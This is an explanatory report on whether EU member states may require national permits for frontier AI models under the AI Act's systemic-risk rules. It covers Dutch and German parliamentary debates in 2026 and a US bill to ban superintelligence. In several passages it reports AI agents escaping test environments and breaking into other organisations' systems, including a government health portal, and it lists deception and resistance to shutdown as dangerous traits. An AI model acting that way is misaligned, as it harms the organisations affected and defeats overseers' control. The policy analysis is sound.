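# National permits for frontier AI models and the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk

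## What the EU requires of the largest AI models, and what a national permit would add

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its text covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens job applications. Chapter V covers the models inside those products, and a few of its provisions apply only to the most capable models, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make. Companies have had to comply with Chapter V since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

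Chapter V does not require a company to get permission before it trains, runs or releases such a model. A government that finds this too loose might want its own permit, which would require companies to get a national authority's approval before training or releasing a frontier model on its territory. No member state appears to have had such a permit in force in early December 2026. Whether a member state may introduce one depends on the permit's purpose and how much of that area EU law already covers.

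### What a regulation leaves to the member states

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and courts directly, in the same terms in all 27 member states, with no need for national legislation. An EU directive, by contrast, sets a result and leaves each national parliament to write the law that achieves it. Article 2 applies the Act to providers wherever they are based, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A laboratory in San Francisco that sells a model in the EU therefore has the same duties as one in Paris.

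The Act aims to set common rules for the EU's internal market, and its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows such rules. A national permit on top of the Act would be legally uncertain, because a member state can lose the power to legislate on a matter that EU law already governs (lawyers call this pre-emption).

Member states still have several duties under the Act. They appoint the market surveillance authorities that police most AI systems, they set penalties, and by 2 August 2027 each must have at least one "regulatory sandbox", a supervised environment for testing new systems. An amending law of July 2026, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added Article 60a, which lets a member state allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as vehicles and machinery. A state that chooses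 to do so must write its own framework for the tests and notify the Commission before using it.

Chapter V has no clause of that kind. Its absence proves little by itself, since member states can legislate on matters outside the Act without the Act's permission. But a national permit for models could not rest on the Act's own text and would have to fit within what the Act leaves to member states.

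### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a public help site, has the consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, including the amendments. Who falls under Chapter V depends on four definitions.

Article 3(63) defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their release. The Commission's working test, given in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, is whether a model can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A FLOP is one elementary calculation, and the size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP.

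A *provider* is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. *Placing on the market* means first supplying the model on the EU market in the course of business, whether paid or free. Offering it for download or through a programming interface counts. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that builds its model into its own chatbot and offers only the chatbot has also placed the model on the market. The same recital exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that the duties do apply to internal use that is essential to a service or affects people's rights in the EU.

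The definition of *systemic risk* separates the top tier from the rest. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. Standard examples are help with making biological weapons and loss of control over an autonomous model.

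Article 51 places a model in the systemic-risk tier if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

A common rule of thumb gives a feel for the number. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs roughly

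6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just over the line.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used for training, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission can therefore designate a widely used model even if training it took relatively little computation.

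The threshold is unsettled. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold for that year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found the Commission still uncommitted, with tens of models about to pass the threshold. The July 2026 text still sets it at 10^25. The Commission can change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

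If a national permit law uses the EU's category of models with systemic risk, its scope will change whenever the Commission changes that category. If the law sets its own numerical threshold instead, it will cover a different set of models, and some companies would need a national permit for models that the EU does not classify as posing systemic risk.

### The duties, from notice to security

A provider's earliest duty is to notify the Commission. Under Article 52, it must do so without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or it learns that the model will meet it. A company normally sets its computing budget before a large training run begins, so the notice can be due long before training ends.

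The provider may attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the top tier. Rejection has no other effect, so it does not suspend training or delay a release. The Commission may also designate a model that it discovers without having been notified by the provider. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it current.

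Documentation comes next. Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model, large or small, and requires the provider to:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or to national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
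- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content, on the AI Office's template.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models present systemic risk. Under Article 54, providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, with the same exemption for open-source models.

Article 55 adds duties that apply only to the top tier. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that may arise from developing the model as well as from releasing or using it. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must also secure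 the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright expand on Article 53, and a much longer chapter on safety and security expands on Article 55. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for handling systemic risk. For each model, it then works through a cycle of identifying the risks, estimating them, comparing them with tiers it has defined in advance, applying safeguards, and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company reports the results to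 the AI Office in a "model report", due in principle by the time of release. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The company itself makes the key decision, which is whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory has promised not to go ahead if it judges the risk unacceptable, but no official has to approve its decision to go ahead.

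The Code is also voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a reference site on the Act, points out that signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Signatories get a weaker benefit, which is the Commission's promise to concentrate on whether they follow the Code.

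The AI Act does not require approval before release, though in practice its rules probably work like a permit for some launches. The AI Office has been holding what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025, and a company that hears serious objections in one of them may well postpone a launch. If it releases the model anyway, the lack of approval is not itself a breach, but the company risks the Commission later proving a breach of Article 53 or 55.

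No company may sell a medicine in the EU without a marketing authorisation, even if the drug is excellent. The AI Act has a similar requirement for certain products. If a high-risk AI system needs an outside assessment and falls under the AI Office's supervision, the new Article 75(1e) requires tests before the system goes on the market, to verify that it is allowed there. The EU legislature wrote that provision in 2026, when frontier models were prominent in the news, but did not extend it to those models.

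### What the Commission can do afterwards

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, and the Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office. A Dutch or Italian authority therefore cannot fine a provider for a poor risk assessment under Article 55. It can ask the Commission to act when it needs that help to carry out its own tasks under the Act.

The Commission's exclusive power under Article 88 covers the enforcement of Chapter V. A national permit would be created by a separate national law with its own authority and penalties, and Article 88 expressly preserves the division of competences in the EU treaties. Whether the substance of Chapter V leaves room for such a law is a different, harder question.

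The Commission's powers range from requesting information to recalling a model. Under Article 91, it may demand the documentation providers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can bring in independent experts.

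Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its obligations, add safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article does not require an evaluation before a restriction, withdrawal or recall, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, as with any request under the article. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

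Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or measures, or withholds access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. The provider first sees the preliminary findings and can respond to them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

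Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can already use its enforcement powers for newer models. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a notice about the change of August 2026, it said it would try dialogue first and use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal information requests to 29 August 2026. The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had published no adequate summary of their training content. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was studying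 answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other firms, and that formal investigations could open that month.

The EU has real power over these models and has begun to use it, but it can act too late. The Commission can compel the recall of a model that runs on its maker's servers, and the maker can switch it off. Once a company has published a model's weights (the file of parameters that lets anyone run it), a recall cannot reach the copies. Harm that occurs during training or internal testing may be over before the Commission first contacts the company. The case for a permit rests mostly on situations like these. For an ordinary chatbot that its maker can update overnight, control after release provides much of the protection a permit would, with less delay.

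### The omnibus and the narrower national role

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the rules for classifying models as posing systemic risk, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, or the Commission's powers over models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* likewise notes that it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. One change does affect the Code. Article 56(6) no longer lets the Commission give a code of practice general validity across the EU, and instead has it publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate.

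The larger change moved power over AI systems towards Brussels. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both. The obvious example is a chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model. The Commission already supervised the model, and national authorities no longer supervise the chatbot either, at least with respect to its maker's duties under the Act. The AI Office also supervises AI built into online platforms and search engines that EU law designates as very large.

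As exceptions, national or sectoral authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, in critical infrastructure, in the administration of justice, and in systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. They also supervise businesses that use another company's AI system (recital 31). If a hospital in Lyon runs an American company's chatbot, French authorities supervise the hospital's use of it.

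If a national authority suspects a breach involving a system it no longer supervises, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers. It must notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market, and it can ask national officials to carry out inspections on its behalf. The Act therefore gives a minister who is worried about a frontier company's product little more than a right to an answer, which very likely makes national permits more attractive to some governments.

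Opponents of a national permit, however, can cite Recital 4 of the omnibus, which calls on the Commission and national authorities to make sure that their supervision of sectoral and national laws does not "create overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement". But a recital is not binding by itself, and this one presupposes that national laws will exist alongside the Act.

### Three tools and three things to control

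The Act relies on two regulatory tools for large models. Under *notification*, the company informs the authority and carries on. Under *control after the fact*, the company acts, and the authority may then investigate, order changes or impose a fine. A *permit*, which legal texts usually call prior authorisation, would be a third tool, under which the company could proceed only once the authority had agreed.

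A national permit would change what happens when the evidence about a new model is mixed and the authority has run out of time. Under the AI Act, the model goes on sale and the Commission has to build a case against it. A permit system would keep the model off the market until the company had made the case for it, even if the evidence were identical. The consequences of doubt, and of a slow or understaffed authority, would therefore shift to the company.

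Whether a national law creates a permit or a notification requirement depends on how it works, not what it is called. A "notification" works as a permit if it comes with a sixty-day waiting period in which the authority may refuse, while a "licence" that the authority must issue to anyone who fills in the form is closer to a notification.

A permit also needs an object, and a government could choose among training a model, using it inside the company that made it, and releasing it to others. The AI Act treats these very unevenly:

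| | Notification | Control after the fact | Permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Yes, for a model within the Act's scope, once the provider knows it will meet the condition | No express power to halt a training run; risks from development fall under Article 55 | None |
| **Internal use** | No separate notice | Depends on whether the use, or an earlier release, brings the model under the Act | None |
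| **Release** | No separate notice under the Act; the Code adds a model report | Evaluation, safeguards, restriction, recall, fines | None |

The right-hand column is empty in every row. A national law could fill it by requiring a permit for training, internal use or release, and how the permit related to EU law would depend on the stage. A release permit would add to the most detailed part of EU law, but it is uncertain how far the Act covers training or internal use.

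The three permits also attach to different parts of a company's business. A training permit attaches to a data centre, which a company can build in another country. A permit for internal use attaches to the servers, or perhaps to the staff who assign the model's work. A release permit attaches to customers. A company that fails to get one in a single member state can still sell in the other 26, which divides the market that Article 114 is meant to keep unified.

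## The Dutch and German debates of autumn 2026 on limiting frontier AI

In September 2026, members of the Dutch and German parliaments asked their governments whether anyone should limit the development of the most capable AI models. Over the summer, models from several companies had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The ideas discussed included a ban, a slowdown and a national safety institute. None of these is a permit, but many of the reasons the two governments gave for caution would also apply to permits.

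### The Dutch cabinet and superintelligent AI

The Dutch debate intensified after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a message on X saying that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. According to EenVandaag's *Verliezen we de controle over AI?* (2026), colleagues replied that AI had a more than 10% chance of being able to wipe out humanity within ten years.

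On 10 September Chris Stoffer, a member of the House of Representatives for the small orthodox Protestant party SGP, asked the government how it judged such warnings (Stoffer 2026, *De veiligheidsrisico's van geavanceerde kunstmatige intelligentie*). His questions went to Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible for the digital economy. On 30 September she told the House that her reply would miss the usual deadline because several ministries had to agree on it (Aerdts 2026, *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*). She answered on 26 October, also on behalf of the minister of justice and security (Aerdts 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*).

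That evening Cedar News reported that the cabinet saw no merit in banning superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities (*Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI*, 2026). The cabinet acknowledged the concerns and did not rule out that rapid progress could eventually create risks that disrupt society.

Aerdts had already addressed the question of a limit in June. A parliamentary committee had asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development or regulate it more. Aerdts (2026), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, replied that the AI Act was the most important framework for regulating AI and that there was no limit at which AI development is prohibited. She then described the extra duties for the largest models and added that the Act's risk categories can change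 as AI develops.

Her answer describes current EU law. She did not say whether the Netherlands had the power to set its own limit, but she treated the AI Act as the place for such rules. Changing the Act's risk categories can bring more models under the existing duties, but a duty to get permission would need new legislation.

In the same letter, Aerdts explained why the cabinet was reluctant to set a limit in advance. She wrote that nobody can foresee exactly how AI will change society, so the cabinet does not plan around one scenario. It wants to follow developments closely and respond to the effects as they appear. This approach is reasonable for gradual changes in the labour market, which took up much of the letter, but it is much less suited to sudden, irreversible accidents, which are the main reason anyone wants a permit.

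Aerdts also showed little enthusiasm for testing AI systems in advance. At question time in June, after reports that AI models could be made to break the law on a large scale, she said that not all AI systems needed such testing, according to Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris*. Requiring a permit for a handful of frontier models would not contradict that statement.

A cabinet could consistently reject a ban on superintelligent AI and accept a permit requirement. A ban needs a definition of something that does not yet exist and would apply however safe a particular system turned out to be, whereas a permit requirement can start from a measurable threshold and let most applicants through. Nothing in Aerdts's June letter suggests that the Dutch cabinet was considering a permit requirement.

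Some Dutch proposals called for an international ban. In an initiative note published by 1848.nl, a site that collects parliamentary papers, a member of the House asked the cabinet to work for a worldwide coalition on AI, with a ban on AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity. The national measure in the same list of requests was a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

### Who could stop a dangerous system

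The most precise legal questions came from the Dutch Senate. On 25 September Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*, asked five members of the government which Dutch and European bodies may detect, investigate, restrict and, if necessary, immediately end a threat that comes from an AI system's own behaviour, and which existing or proposed legal provisions give them those powers. Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, was responding to the incidents in which OpenAI's models had compromised other companies' systems during internal tests.

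The European response includes the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model, but this power may not cover models still in training or internal testing. In the Dutch debate, Nicolaï focused on the intelligence services.

Nicolaï found that the intelligence services' legal tasks were designed for human opponents. A draft law on the services, then out for public consultation, would have the civilian intelligence service (AIVD) investigate organisations and people whose aims or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the state. Nicolaï asked who would be investigated if an AI system caused harm that nobody had intended. The subject might be the company, its directors or developers, the system itself, or the infrastructure it runs on.

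The problem is probably smaller for the AIVD than for its military counterpart, the MIVD. The AIVD's task covers dangerous activities as well as dangerous aims, so a company that ran reckless tests might fall under it even without any hostile purpose. The MIVD provision that Nicolaï quoted concerns activities whose *aim* is to harm the armed forces, so it is a much poorer fit for an AI agent that accidentally enters a military network. Nicolaï also asked whether the services could open an emergency investigation if an autonomous system began attacking vital Dutch infrastructure, or whether the case would first have to fit one of their ordinary tasks.

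Even with good answers on all these points, an intelligence service's power to investigate a company would not include the power to refuse that company permission to run a model, and the draft law is meant to find threats, not to license products.

Nicolaï also asked whether the incidents of 2026 had changed the government's assessment of the threat. In December 2024 the two services and the national counterterrorism coordinator had concluded that autonomous AI capable of gaining control over people was no threat to national security for the time being, and that the chance of it becoming one was very small. In October 2026 the head of the AIVD, Simone Smit, said in a podcast that AI was perhaps even a threat in its own right, according to Metro's *AIVD-baas waarschuwt voor AI als eigenstandige dreiging* (2026). Her remark clearly departs from the 2024 position, although a podcast remark is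 weaker evidence than a revised threat assessment.

Two members of the governing parties D66 and CDA had asked about the break-ins earlier. On 14 September, Aerdts (2026) postponed her reply in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Zwinkels* because the bodies involved needed more time to analyse such recent events. A permit authority would often face the same difficulty with a new model.

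### Guardrails abroad and a vision at home

New rules also came up in the September debate on the national budget, the main political debate of the Dutch year. Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, wanted the House to consider new rules for AI and set up a safety institute. Other members mostly joked about Prime Minister Rob Jetten's use of AI to write social media posts. Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* reports that CDA leader Henri Bontenbal supported Dassen on both points but doubted that a budget debate was the right occasion.

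Jetten responded warmly. According to Nieuws.nl, he wanted an institute, preferably together with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. He also planned to use the United Nations General Assembly the following week to discuss much tighter guardrails with like-minded countries. China and the United States would not take part.

Jetten was therefore willing to go further than the AI Act, and to do so without the two countries that lead in AI, but he looked for partners first. A permit that several countries adopted together would be harder for a company to avoid than a Dutch one. It would still face the same test under EU law in each member state that joined, because an agreement among governments outside the EU's legislative process does not change which powers the AI Act leaves to member states.

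By November the plans had become more cautious. According to the summary on the government's website, Rijksoverheid, the AI vision *Kiezen voor AI voor iedereen* ("Choosing AI for everyone") commits the cabinet only to examining whether to set up a safety institute. The cabinet relies on the AI Act for safe and responsible use, and wants to help companies and public bodies apply it. The summary does not mention a permit for models.

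The vision has more definite plans for building AI. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) reports that the government has set aside €120 million, available from 2027, to take part in a European AI project. Early in 2027 the government will set out how much computing power the country needs and present a plan for an AI computing centre in Groningen. A training permit would apply to much the same kind of facility the cabinet is trying to attract.

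The Netherlands was also late in organising the supervision that EU law already required. In April, Aerdts opened a consultation on the bill to implement the AI Act (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels*, 2026). Under the bill, existing regulators would each supervise AI in their own field, and the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would coordinate them. In June she told the House that the country was in a vacuum, because part of the Act applied but the government had not yet appointed the supervisors. Evaluating a frontier model before its release would be harder than most of the work those regulators were waiting to start.

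### Germany wants to catch up

In Germany the idea of slowing down came partly from the industry. Nicolaï's questions cite reports in the Dutch newspaper NRC, from 12 and 13 September, that Anthropic's chief had called on AI companies to slow down while they still could and that rival companies agreed on slower development under supervision. The German government opposed throttling AI development in Europe, according to *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026).

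The Greens then requested a debate in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, which took place on 25 September. WNOZ's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* summarises the speeches. Karl Lauterbach, a Social Democrat and former health minister, called for slower development of new models. He argued that within two years at the latest, AI would do most of the work of developing AI. He also said Germany should build up its own AI capabilities, because otherwise it would face "brutal" dependence on others.

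These demands are compatible only if the slowdown applies to the leading companies. A German training permit would instead delay developers in Germany, who are trying to catch up, and would not affect a training run in Texas. A release permit would affect the American companies, but only by keeping their products from German customers, and a company that loses one national market may well keep developing at the same speed. Lauterbach's position makes most sense as a case for an international agreement, or at least for a rule that covers a market too large for companies to give up.

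Franziska Brantner, the Greens' co-leader, pointed to the models that had escaped from tests. She wanted supervisors who could deal with the companies as equals, and rules on liability. Making companies pay for harm gives them a reason to be careful, but still lets them decide whether to release a model. Tobias Ebenberger of the far-right AfD also voiced concern, saying that nobody could want an artificial superintelligence that had slipped out of control.

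Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU, parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, put more weight on making it easier to start AI companies, and called for global safety standards. Germany was also setting up its own AI safety institute, which Jarzombek said should be a team that could help and also defend, rather than a classic public authority. Such a team could supply the expertise that a permit scheme needs, but another body would need the legal power to refuse permits.

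In February, the German cabinet had already adopted a bill to implement the AI Act. The bill named the Federal Network Agency as the main supervisor, left financial services with the financial regulator and provided for a test environment for new AI. *Innovation statt strenger Regulierung* (Henrich, 2026) reports that the government added no requirements beyond the EU's. On the day the cabinet adopted the bill, the digital ministry announced that it would push in Brussels for further relief.

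Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, objected that Germany could have done more, because the AI Act expressly allows stricter national rules in some areas, such as worker protection. He was right that the government had made a political choice there, but his example does not apply to frontier models. A clause that lets a state protect employees from their employer's software does not let it license the models behind that software.

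### Von der Leyen's call for pacing

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more open to slowing AI development than the German government. In her September State of the Union address, she called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries.

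Her speech did not change the law, and the Commission cannot set a speed limit for the industry under its existing powers. A binding limit would need either new EU legislation, approved by the European Parliament and the member states' governments, or an agreement with countries outside the EU.

Members of the European Parliament were divided. Sceptics pointed out that most of the leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). If the EU adopted a rule on pacing, a member state would probably find it harder to defend a separate permit, because EU law would then regulate more of what the permit covers.

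The Dutch and German governments do not speak for the other 25 EU member states. A Bulgarian bill from September 2026 addressed limits on frontier AI on national security grounds.

### Power, effect and cost

Politicians in these debates gave several reasons for leaving the matter to the EU or to international talks, often without distinguishing between them. They said that national governments lacked the legal power to impose limits, that national limits would have no effect, and that limits would be costly for domestic industry. These are separate obstacles, and each applies to a different kind of permit.

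The governments developed the legal obstacle less than the others. Aerdts called the AI Act the main framework, and Germany stayed within it, but neither position amounts to saying that EU law forbids a national permit. There is a case that it does. According to a Dutch parliamentary paper published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette's website, the Act sets equal requirements across the EU for the developers and users of high-risk systems. If the same reasoning holds for models, a permit in one country would make the requirements unequal. A government that believed this was the only obstacle would have good reason to ask Brussels for an EU-wide permit.

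The argument that a national permit would have little effect is strong against a training permit, since the largest training runs mostly take place elsewhere, but weaker against a release permit. In June the same committee asked Aerdts whether dependence on American AI companies made the government less willing or able to regulate. She answered that it did not prevent the Netherlands and the EU from regulating AI, citing the AI Act, which covers every AI system sold in the EU wherever its maker developed it. A national release permit could reach foreign companies in the same way, but it would not protect a country from a model that escapes during a test abroad. An OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's health statistics portal, for example, and the government could not have prevented this by refusing the model a release permit.

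Cost was the most influential objection in Germany, but it is hard to reconcile with the objection that a national permit would have little effect. If nearly all frontier developers are abroad, a permit with a high threshold would burden few domestic ones. It could burden many only if the country had an industry for the permit to control. France and Germany asked in 2025 for the EU's computing threshold to be raised, which suggests that they expected at least some local companies to cross it.

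A release permit requirement might mainly hurt businesses that use foreign models. In an answer of 31 August, published by 1848.nl, the Dutch cabinet estimated that an export ban on a single AI model would have little direct effect on Dutch competitiveness, because enough good alternatives were available. Refusing one model a permit would affect Dutch users in much the same way as a foreign export ban on it. The estimate would no longer hold if the permit requirement delayed every leading model at once, and the cabinet warned that similar decisions might have a different effect in future.

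## A permit before release: an American bill applied to an EU country

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a kind of release permit that no EU member state appears to have. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, presented it on 23 September 2026. The bill is unlikely to become law soon, but its approval rule is specific enough to show what would happen if an EU country copied it.

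### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill would permanently forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition, covering systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that today's models already meet that definition.

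The ban also applies to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Among these, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify their own functions. The French technology site Clubic also lists resistance to being switched off. It reports that a model with such characteristics would be disconnected from the internet at once and, if the danger persisted, destroyed within 30 days.

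Separate rules would apply to "advanced AI systems", which the House version generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The AI Act uses the same number but counts only floating-point operations. It also lets a provider continue after crossing the threshold, whereas the American bill would require a company to stop.

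The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was still unreleased, until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The pause has no end date, so it would last longer if Congress were slow to fund the department.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit its plans before development, then apply separately for final approval to release the finished model to the public. A company could therefore hold a charter, train a model with the department's knowledge and still not be allowed to release it. This final approval is a release permit in the strictest sense, because the department would be judging a finished model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that officials could inspect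 powerful models before release.

The penalties are much harsher than anything in the AI Act. Company decision-makers who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting outside any company. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The company could lose its authorisation, its intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in their press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

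Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was needed.

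The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Commerce Committee, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Oversight Committee. The Senate bill has not moved since, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, although only the president can formally do so. He plans to bring the bill back in January, when the Democrats, who won the midterm elections, take control of both chambers and of which bills get a vote. President Trump could still veto it, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released.

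### A copy in one member state

Suppose a member state copies only the final approval and leaves out the ban, the pause and the charter. Its law forbids supplying customers in the country with a general-purpose AI model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more until a national authority has approved the model. The authority must refuse if its tests show that the model can help design biological weapons, deceive its supervisors or resist being switched off. A company that releases a model without approval pays a fine.

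The text would be close to the American one, but a member state's legal position is closer to California's than to Congress's. Congress would be legislating for the whole American market, while a member state would be legislating for only part of the EU market, in an area where the EU has already legislated. The European equivalent of the Sanders bill would be an amendment to Chapter V of the AI Act.

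### How EU law displaces a national law

The internal market is a *shared competence*, meaning that both the EU and its member states may make laws about it. Under Article 2(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, member states may act to the extent that the EU has not. A protocol attached to the treaties limits this restriction by stating that, when the EU acts in an area, its action "only covers those elements governed by the Union act in question". How far an EU law on AI restricts national parliaments therefore depends on which elements of the subject it governs.

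Whether a member state may require its own permit depends partly on the legal basis of the EU law. If every member state could add its own conditions to common rules adopted under Article 114, the differences between national laws would return and the common rules would lose their justification. Laws under Article 114 therefore often bring *maximum harmonisation*, which means that a member state may neither weaken nor tighten the rules within the area they cover. Under *minimum harmonisation*, the EU sets minimum requirements and each state may adopt stricter ones.

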